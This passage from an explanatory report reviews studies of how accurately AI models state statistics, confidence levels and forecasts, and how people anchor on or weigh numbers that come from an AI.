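| Microsoft Copilot, second try | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google's summary above its search results (two figures for some quarters) | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
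| Llama 3.1 without web access, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, second run | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

ChatGPT answered from an old edition of the statistics, citing an ONS page whose data stop in 2018. The ONS has since revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 points each. The old and revised pages are both still online, with nearly identical addresses.

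Google's search summary probably gave, at least in part, growth since the same quarter a year earlier instead of growth since the previous quarter. The four official quarterly changes compound to 3.7 percent (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037), which is how much GDP grew between the last quarter of 1972 and the last quarter of 1973. That matches one of the two figures the summary gave for the fourth quarter. The correct ONS page was the top result in the ordinary search listing. Claude came close to a similar mistake when it found the right page with yearly figures selected instead of quarterly ones, but it gave no answer.

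Llama had no web access and gave a different answer on each of four runs, which suggests it made the answers up. A small version of DeepSeek, also offline, wrote out its reasoning, which shows how it made up its figures. It assumed that the economy had grown by 5 or 6 percent that year, tried several sets of quarterly changes, and produced 4, 3, 5 and −2 percent, which it labeled hypothetical. From these it calculated annual growth of about 6 percent, but they compound to 10 percent.

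In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributes the errors mainly to search algorithms that picked old pages. This explanation fits ChatGPT exactly, but the evidence for Copilot is weaker. According to the society's report, Copilot may also have used a superseded page, but its first answer doesn't match the old ONS page that ChatGPT cited. The explanation also can't account for errors by models that had no search. The trial was very small, with one question and a few attempts per tool, and the products were changing as it ran. When Nellis and Furness checked again in September, Google's chatbot and its search summary agreed with each other.

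### What models remember

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory of eight models by having them answer questions without search or documents. The models got the same 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The correct answers came from official sources in each country. In English, the models averaged 49 percent for the UK and 50 percent for the US, but 20 percent for Nigeria. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and American questions and 28 or 29 percent on the Nigerian ones.

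The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5 on 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries. It got 96 percent right on culture and 98 percent on politics, but 26 percent on statistics. Someone who had tested it only on capitals and presidents would trust its answers about fertility rates far too much.

Language explains only a small part of this. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average from 20 to 11 percent, and letting the models reply in English to questions in Nigerian languages changed it by less than two percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues think the main obstacle is the figures' format. The statistics are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose.

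That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and the Nigerian results have another possible explanation. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 rely on a single 2024 survey whose final report came out in 2025, perhaps too late to be in some of the models' training data. The researchers reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three of those. The correct answers to the continent-wide questions came from databases that anyone can download, so if the format of the data is the obstacle, the problem is probably tables in general, not PDFs in particular.

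Claude Opus 5 got 74 percent of the statistical questions wrong, but not all of those errors were invented figures. The grader, also Claude Opus 5, counted refusals as errors, although the prompt did not encourage refusing because it told models to reply with only the answer. The World Bank and national surveys also publish different fertility rates for the same country, and each question accepted one source as correct, so a model that remembered the other figure could be marked wrong unless the grading notes allowed for it. *NaijaFacts* can therefore show that a model did not produce the expected figure from memory, but not whether it invented a figure, refused or gave another source's figure. It also does not fully establish that the model lacked the information, since Buckmann and colleagues found information about US counties inside Llama 3 that its written answers did not contain.

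Chatbots also have trouble with American data when the question is specific enough. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, asked models about public education and workforce data. The models explained concepts well but did much worse on particular figures, such as one school's enrolment.

### When the model has the documents

*FinVeriQA* (2026) asked a small Mistral model for the current share prices of ten companies. Without data, the model's answers were off by 210 percent on average, and none came within 5 percent of the actual price. When the prompt included a live quote, all ten answers were exactly right. Some of the wrong answers may have been outdated prices rather than inventions. For example, the model gave $1,630 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the price was $322.88. Alphabet did trade near $1,630 in late 2020, before it split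 each share into twenty.

Finding a number in an archive is much harder than copying one from a prompt. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the software company Databricks, asks 133 questions about the US Treasury's bulletins, which contain over 26 million numbers across 89,000 pages. Many questions require calculation as well as lookup, and the Treasury often revised its figures in later issues. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered under 5 percent correctly from memory and under 12 percent with web access. When they had the bulletins and could search them, they averaged 34.1 percent.

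Even with the bulletins available, when they had no need to recall or invent figures, the models failed on about two-thirds of the questions. To see how much of this came from misreading scanned tables, Databricks converted the pages into structured text with its own commercial software. Accuracy rose from roughly 34 to 40 percent, a relative gain of 16.1 percent. Most of the failures must therefore have come from choosing the wrong table or edition, calculating incorrectly, or misreading tables in ways that the conversion did not fix.

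*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) can separate these causes more finely. For each of its 70 tasks on scanned federal accounts, it lists known wrong answers and the mistakes that lead to them, such as dividing by the wrong total. In 60 tasks, at least one wrong answer comes from a misprinted or easily misread figure. In a task on the Census Bureau's spending, for example, the 1979 volume prints a faulty subtotal, and an agent that copies it gets the wrong answer, 9.13. To catch the error, the agent has to check the subtotal against the rest of the table or a later volume. On the 13 tasks that ask for a share of a total, ten agents succeeded in 44.1 percent of attempts, and the best of them in 69.2 percent.

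Tests of this kind also contain errors. *TreasuryQA Bench* audited seven questions from *OfficeQA Pro* and found one whose official answer no model could have reached from the converted text. A perfect system might therefore score somewhat below 100 percent.

Scores on the Treasury bulletins have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), published in May, reports 50 percent for GPT-5.5, two months after the average of 34.1 percent. It also advertises 46 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.4. If both figures described the same comparison, GPT-5.4 would have answered only about 7 percent correctly, so they probably come from different comparisons.

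### Search and code

For the most widely reported statistics, search seems to have largely solved the problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen major US indicators, such as inflation and unemployment, every hour until the government released the official figure. As a check, they kept the models running for five days afterward, and the estimates moved to the official figure. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are not especially recent. But every financial news site repeats these figures within minutes, and the prompt specified the exact figure, including the unit, whether to exclude volatile prices, and whether to compare with the previous month or year.

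For lesser-known statistics, a model can write a program that fetches the number from the agency's database. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 requests for data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, including one for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Every request named the dataset to use, and Necula ran each one three times under four conditions.

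| What the model received | Exactly right (%) | Wrong among programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the dataset's name | 27.8 | 64.8 |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1 | 33.3 |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7 | 20.7 |

Almost none of these errors can be invented figures, because the programs took their data from Eurostat. Without the description, the most common error was selecting the wrong slice of the data, such as the whole population when the question was about the labour force. This happened in 39 of 90 runs. With the description, it happened in only four, so supplying the right definitions can prevent most of these errors.

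The extra attempts helped only with programs that crashed, broke the safety rules or printed something malformed, because the model got another try only in those cases. Nothing flagged a program that ran smoothly but returned a wrong number, so the model didn't get to retry it. Of the 21 wrong answers that remained in the condition with error messages, nine had the wrong form (the requests called for a single value, a series or a ranking), six had the wrong unit, four had wrong values and two used the wrong slice of the data. A wrong unit is easy to overlook. If unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent, it has gone up by one percentage point or by 25 percent, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell that the program calculated the wrong one.

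The first version of Necula's experiment also shows how a test can exaggerate the problem. The prompt did not specify how to label rankings or units, and the grader rejected answers whose figures were correct. With three attempts and error messages, the score was 53.3 percent, and it rose to 76.7 percent once the prompt included the required format.

These scores come from tasks of very different difficulty, so they can't show a trend over time. They do suggest that the main source of error depends on the tools a model has. Models that answer from memory, including the strong models of 2026, are unreliable on any figure that people seldom repeat in prose. Models with search or database access have much less need to invent figures, and their remaining errors come mostly from choosing the wrong real one. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* gives the example of a system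 that takes "inflation" to mean whichever price index is easiest to find.

A chatbot with search could likewise give the restaurant owner any of several published failure rates. She is more likely to get the one she needs if she names the Bureau of Labor Statistics and asks for the share of US food and accommodation businesses that closed within a year of opening. She can then check the answer against the bureau's table.

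## Probabilities and forecasts that models state

The chatbot generated the 37.4 percent chance of survival it gave the restaurant owner token by token, like any other figure, and no table can confirm it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". According to the paper, models learn from people how to sound sure, but not how often people who sound sure are right.

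This warning is fair, but it doesn't prove that such percentages are uninformative, because a model's correct answers are also just text. Llama 3's hidden states held information about US counties that its written answers left out, and a model might likewise hold information about how reliable an answer is. The written percentage may not match that information, so researchers have to test whether it does.

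Confidence in an answer is different from the probability of an event. If a chatbot says it is 85 percent sure that Canberra is Australia's capital, the percentage describes its confidence in an answer that is already right or wrong. If it gives an 85 percent chance of rain on Saturday, nobody knows the outcome yet, and 85 percent may be the best forecast anyone could make. A model can be good at judging its own answers but bad at forecasting events, or the reverse.

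### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability as a fraction, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

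Suppose a model gives a probability of 85 percent for each of many events, and 60 percent of them happen. Its forecast scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 on each event that happens and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 on each one that doesn't. The average is 0.6 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.7225, or about 0.30. The forecasts correctly implied that the events were more likely than not, yet a forecast of 50 percent every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The 85 percent forecasts would score better than that only if more than 67.5 percent of the events happened.

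In general, if a model gives every event probability p and a share q of them happen, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The term (p − q)² is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.0625. The other 0.24 would remain even if the model had said exactly 60 percent, and a forecaster can reduce it only by giving higher probabilities to the events that are more likely to happen. If half of the events have a 90 percent chance and the other half a 30 percent chance, a forecaster who gives those figures scores 0.15 on average.

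Predicting a 55.3 percent chance of survival for every food and accommodation business, which is the sector's five-year survival rate, would score 0.247 by this measure, almost the same as predicting 50 percent for each.

### Confidence in an answer

Xiong and colleagues (2024), cited in Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80 and 100 percent, and mostly on multiples of five. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stated about 98 percent confidence on average but was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was clean, and mildly overconfident when that evidence was buried.

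GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. A user who knew the model's record could read 98 as 82, but the corrected figure would be almost the same for every answer and would not help the user decide which ones to check. Fable 5's confidence values varied more. After the study provisionally regraded some answers, fewer were marked wrong, but about half of those still had a stated confidence above 80.

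More capable models are not always better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual success on proof tasks. The gap was 12 or 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 27 points for Gemini 3, even though Gemini 3 was the second most successful model in one of the tasks. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point.

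*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the larger model in a generation always got the better (lower) Brier score, and interprets this as a sign of better calibration. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.09 if it is right 90 percent of the time, but 0.24 if it is right 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is stronger evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model cannot score worse than 0.25, whatever its accuracy.

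Stated confidence also fails some simple consistency checks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be correct, so the percentages should add up to 100. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198 and 315 percent, depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence. When the user supplied the option, the total was lower, at 135 to 243 percent. Someone who asks about only one option would see nothing odd, because even a total of 300 percent averages 75 percent per option.

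The confidence a model states also depends on the format of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats, including a number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The researchers had decided in advance that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or more if they measured one stable property of the model. Every correlation was well below that, and one was slightly negative. Some of the models were very small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, so the leading systems may be more consistent across formats.

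### Confidence and commitment

Even if stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, it may indicate how committed a model is to that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or withdraw it and say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it rated its confidence.

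Kumaran compared how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model later kept or withdrew it. For correctness, the measure was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 expected by chance. The same measure was used to compare kept answers with withdrawn ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average.

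Kumaran compared stated confidence with the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer tokens, which ordinary users rarely see. The token probabilities showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with values of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

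The gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right. For example, if a model withdraws every answer that it rates below 70, its confidence will predict the withdrawals very well. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (a median of 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). The test is valid only if the token probabilities capture most of the model's information about its own correctness. That assumption is reasonable for models that answer directly, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text. In reasoning models, stated confidence was better than token probabilities at identifying right answers in four of seven comparisons.

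Evidence from the hidden state of one model, Gemma 4, supports this. Kumaran read the state immediately after the model answered, before any mention of withdrawing the answer. A simple classifier could use that state to predict whether the model would later withdraw its answer with a score of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with a score of only about 0.66.

So a stated 90 percent mostly predicts that the model will keep its answer. It still gives some information about whether the answer is right, because every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, and the newest commercial models' verdicts fit their stated confidence better than GPT-4.1's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. That may not be real progress, because on Kumaran's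 account a model's verdicts and stated confidence can agree closely while neither is a good guide to the truth.

### How new information moves a probability

A useful probability should change when the facts do. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang gave models a situation and a hypothesis, then one sentence that should make the hypothesis more or less likely. Wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, for example, but a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Jhang measured movement as half the difference between the two updated probabilities. If a model gives 85 percent after the supporting sentence and 45 percent after the opposing one, the movement is 20 points.

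All 15 model set-ups moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When "Someone said that" replaced "Here is something else you learned", the movement shrank in 13 of them, by 2 to 9 points. Some of these reductions are below the five points that Jhang had set as the minimum worth caring about, and giving hearsay less weight is sensible. In the first seven set-ups, Jhang also found that the anonymous wording made the models move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend.

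Asking models for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The way a user asks could therefore change an answer from certain to merely probable. The experiment can't show whether the models changed their estimates enough, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should change them.

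### Probabilities in words

Chatbots often write "likely" or "possible" instead of a percentage. This avoids false precision, but it only helps if the model uses the word to mean roughly what the reader takes it to mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven such expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

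The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for the models and about 37 percent for people. The human average is misleading because some people take the word to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50 percent. The models' numbers were also higher than people's for "unlikely", "improbable", "likely" and "probable", and the evidence that the shift is larger for the negative words is borderline. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100 percent, and they came to about 96 for the models but only 85 for people.

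The number a model gives when asked what a word like "likely" means does not show how often the model is right when it uses that word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to convert the hedges in models' answers into numbers. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. The researchers then fitted new values to each model's record of right and wrong answers, and these did better than other methods that use a single answer.

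In many applications, a statistical program calculates a risk and a chatbot describes it to the user. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of one event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and had them choose the best phrase from a list. The models mostly chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again. But they often chose a phrase implying a higher probability for the lower of two risks, as when a model calls a 35 percent risk "likely" and a 55 percent risk "unlikely". Giving them the key statistics in advance reduced the scenario's effect on their choices but did not fix the errors, so the difficulty seems to lie in putting numbers into words.

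The models did even worse at describing how certain a prediction was, but that task may have been unfair. Near the middle of the scale, the typical spread of the simulated predictions ranged from less than 2 to about 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all of these fairly certain, but the scoring penalised models that left some of the phrases unused. Most of the nine models were also small, although one was GPT-5.4.

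### Models against expert forecasters

Forecasts of public events are the strongest evidence in favour of stated probabilities, and models have improved at them quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, so no model could have memorised the answers. On 200 of them, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) lists other discouraging early results. Single models without search were near chance, and on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than forecasting the base rate.

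In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Unlike a chatbot that writes a percentage from memory, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

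The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race that ended two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

A second objection is about what the scores measure. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

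| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Dominus found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of 527 entries demonstrably beat the price and 442 were demonstrably worse. The baseline models got nearly all of their skill from a number in the prompt, and they would have done better by copying it. These models lacked the search and other tools that many competitors used, so their 51.5 is a fair estimate for a model without tools but not for a system like Cassi's. The superforecasters also saw the price.

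In a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and models forecast in the same season, which avoids the problem of the old human baseline. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the spring round had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and that ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. In the newest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is nowhere near statistically significant. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of bots still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points.

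De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the best models are now close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people, with general chatbots about six months behind the specialised systems. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results support the claim that AI forecasters equal the best people, but not yet that they beat them.

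### Estimating the economy in real time

In another test with a strong human benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had four models with web search estimate sixteen US economic indicators before their release. They compared these estimates, called nowcasts because they concern a period that is under way or has just ended, with the consensus of professional economists that Bloomberg compiles. The overall score gives more weight to indicators that move the stock market, and a forecaster who matches the consensus gets 0. GPT-5 tied with the consensus at +0.004, and the other three models scored below zero.

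A model could also have tied by finding the consensus online and repeating it. Zhao and colleagues point out that Bloomberg's survey is behind a paywall, and they ran three tests for copying:

- They measured the distance between each model's last estimate and the consensus. The median was 0.42 of the typical surprise in that indicator, and the estimates did not move closer to the consensus as the release approached.
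- They checked whether daily changes in the estimates of inflation and GDP followed changes in public forecasts. The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.11, and half of the correlations were negative.
- They looked at whether GPT-5's largest revisions came within a day of new forecasts from the regional Federal Reserve banks. They did not cluster there.

This is good evidence against simple copying. It doesn't show that the estimates are independent of the experts, because the prompt included an instruction to gather "expert consensus" along with other information. A model could pass all three tests by starting from published forecasts and adjusting them. Human forecasters do this too, and it isn't a problem for someone who just wants a good estimate.

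GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 inflation was a grounded number by this report's definition, because it changed for identifiable reasons. In early April, the estimate was around 2.7 percent. On 8 April, a report showed that petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that included a warning of higher inflation. The estimate rose to about 3 percent that day. This was still below the official figure of 3.3 percent, but the estimate had moved in the right direction.

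The models did worst on consumer inflation, retail sales and a second price index, which accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall against the consensus. A later trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that one cause was straying too far from the consensus. When the model worked alone, its forecasts differed from the consensus by about one and a half times as much as the actual figures did, and they were on the correct side of it only 38 percent of the time. A team of agents, one of which checked the work, stayed much closer to the consensus, got the direction right 54 percent of the time and scored slightly above it.

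These results all come from a small number of releases. The researchers also simulated hourly bets on the models' estimates, and several models did well against the Federal Reserve banks on GDP and unemployment. But GPT-5's 1,423 bets on one GDP figure all depended on the same outcome, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,423 independent bets would be.

### When a stated probability carries information

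The percentages that the best forecasting systems give deserve some trust. These systems search for current information, and outsiders have scored them on many questions whose answers are now known. Someone who asks such a system about an election or an interest rate can check its track record and discount the probability if the record shows overconfidence.

That record may not carry over to other kinds of question. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Forecasts about AI itself have also gone badly. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss is weak evidence, but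 Alexander describes a run of forecasts that were all too low.

The restaurant owner's 37.4 percent has none of these supports. She is asking about a private business that no news site covers, and partly about what would happen if she signed a particular lease or hired a particular cook. Nobody has scored the chatbot's forecasts for thousands of similar restaurants. A bank could do so by recording a probability for every loan applicant, but the results would take five years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The bank could learn something sooner by scoring one-year survival instead.

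She does have one number based on recorded outcomes: 55.3 percent of food and accommodation businesses survive five years. She can ask the chatbot what makes her restaurant different and check whether those reasons are true. If they don't justify lowering the estimate from 55 to 37 percent, she should stay near 55.

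## How far people move towards a number from an AI

The restaurant owner has good reason to ignore the chatbot's 37.4 percent and stay near 55, but she may find that hard. Anchors shift people's estimates as well as models', sometimes even when people know the number is arbitrary. Advice also shifts people's estimates, but for a better reason, which is that the adviser may know something they don't. A chatbot's figure can be both an anchor and advice, so it is hard to tell whether someone who follows it has reasoned badly or sensibly trusted the source.

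### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They showed people a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) gives the estimates as 25 percent for people who saw the 10 and 45 percent for people who saw the 65.

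Jacowitz and Kahneman later introduced the anchoring index that Huang and colleagues used on language models. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, which means the gap between the answers was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study of 156 students, the median answer to one question was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after a low anchor and 1,500 miles after a high one.

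Irrelevant numbers can also influence professionals. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious injury and decided how much to award the victim. Some judges first ruled on a motion claiming that the case fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, a threshold that had no bearing on the victim's losses. They awarded $882,000 on average, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who did not rule on the motion.

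### Why an anchor might pull

Anchoring has three main explanations. According to the oldest, *insufficient adjustment*, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because a range of values seems plausible, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. According to *selective recall*, asking whether the answer is above 65 percent brings to mind facts that fit a high answer, and these facts shape the estimate. According to *scale distortion*, the anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not what people believe about the world. Someone who vaguely thinks the share is modest might write 25 after seeing 10 but 45 after seeing 65, because 45 looks modest beside 65.

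Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) think earlier experiments ruled out selective recall. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, they tested insufficient adjustment. If people need time to move away from an anchor, those in a hurry should stay closer to it. In the first of four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that each river was longer or shorter than a value about half or twice its true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after the high values than after the low ones. But people with a time limit of about two minutes were not significantly more anchored than those with no limit.

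That result alone is not decisive, because the people with the time limit finished in less than half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. The other three studies found no effect of time either. The four studies had 898 participants in total, and anchoring appeared clearly only in the two that used the traditional format. It weakened or disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The effect is therefore better established than any explanation of it, and there is little basis for telling the restaurant owner that she can avoid anchoring by thinking longer.

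### Numbers that people know are random

Anchoring on a number that might be informative is easy to reproduce. In 2014, the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with about 5,000 people, confirmed the effect on four estimation questions, although the groups' answers differed by less than in the original 1995 experiment. The Many Labs researchers truthfully told people that the answer was above or below the anchor, so the anchor was informative. Even in the original experiment, students could reasonably have assumed that a researcher would not pick an absurd number.

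The evidence is weaker for numbers that are plainly irrelevant. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had students draw a slip of paper from a bag. In the anchoring groups, the number on it was always 1,930. Some students compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates than those whose slip had no number. From five such studies, Wilson and colleagues conclude that a random number can influence an unrelated estimate if people pay enough attention to it, and that warnings do not reliably prevent this. People who knew more about the subject were less affected.

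Studies of prices are less consistent. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for products such as a bottle of wine. Students with higher digits then named much higher maximum prices. A similar Swedish study got similar results, but two others, which rolled dice in front of the participants, found no effect. The dice may have made it clearer that the number meant nothing, or the difference may be because these two studies asked for selling prices instead of buying prices.

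Some people may also take a random number as a hint. When Chapman and Johnson questioned participants after an experiment with social security digits, about a third said they had thought the digits were informative. But those participants' answers followed the digits less closely than the others' did, so this misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation.

### Weight on advice

To measure the pull of advice, researchers have people make an estimate, show them the advice and let them revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they cover:

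weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Suppose she first guesses 20, an AI says 60, and she settles on 40. She moved half of the way to the AI's number, so her weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5. If the true value is 25, her error has grown from 5 to 15, because she moved in the right direction but too far. A weight of 0.125 would have taken her exactly to 25, and any weight above 0.25 would have left her with a larger error than ignoring the AI.

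The right weight depends on how accurate the two estimates tend to be. If their errors are independent and neither source leans high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = V(own) / (V(own) + V(advice)),

where V is the average squared error of each source. Advice from someone equally accurate deserves a weight of 0.5. The average of 314 such people's guesses deserves 314/315, or nearly 1, while a number unrelated to the truth deserves about 0. Nobody knows these errors exactly, so in practice people have to judge how reliable the source is. A fabricated number that looks measured may therefore receive the weight that a measurement would deserve.

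People usually give other people's advice too little weight. They typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards it, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible explanations: people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and their first estimate acts as an anchor. In these experiments, anchoring can therefore reduce the influence of advice as well as increase it.

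The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a trivial change in the person's estimate produces a huge weight. Researchers often drop such cases, or count weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the weight as a measure of trust, but people can move towards a number they do not trust, or change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

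### When the adviser is an algorithm

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure. Weight on advice averaged 0.45 when the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to earlier participants. It was also higher with the algorithm label for forecasts of a song's chart position (0.37 against 0.21) and of whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). A group of 119 researchers, asked to predict the result for attraction, expected people to prefer the human advice.

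The preference has limits. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Ordinary participants also gave algorithms too little weight. In another experiment, people learned that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 others. By the formula above, that estimate should get a weight of nearly 1, but they gave it 0.34. They gave a single random participant's guess a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 would have been appropriate.

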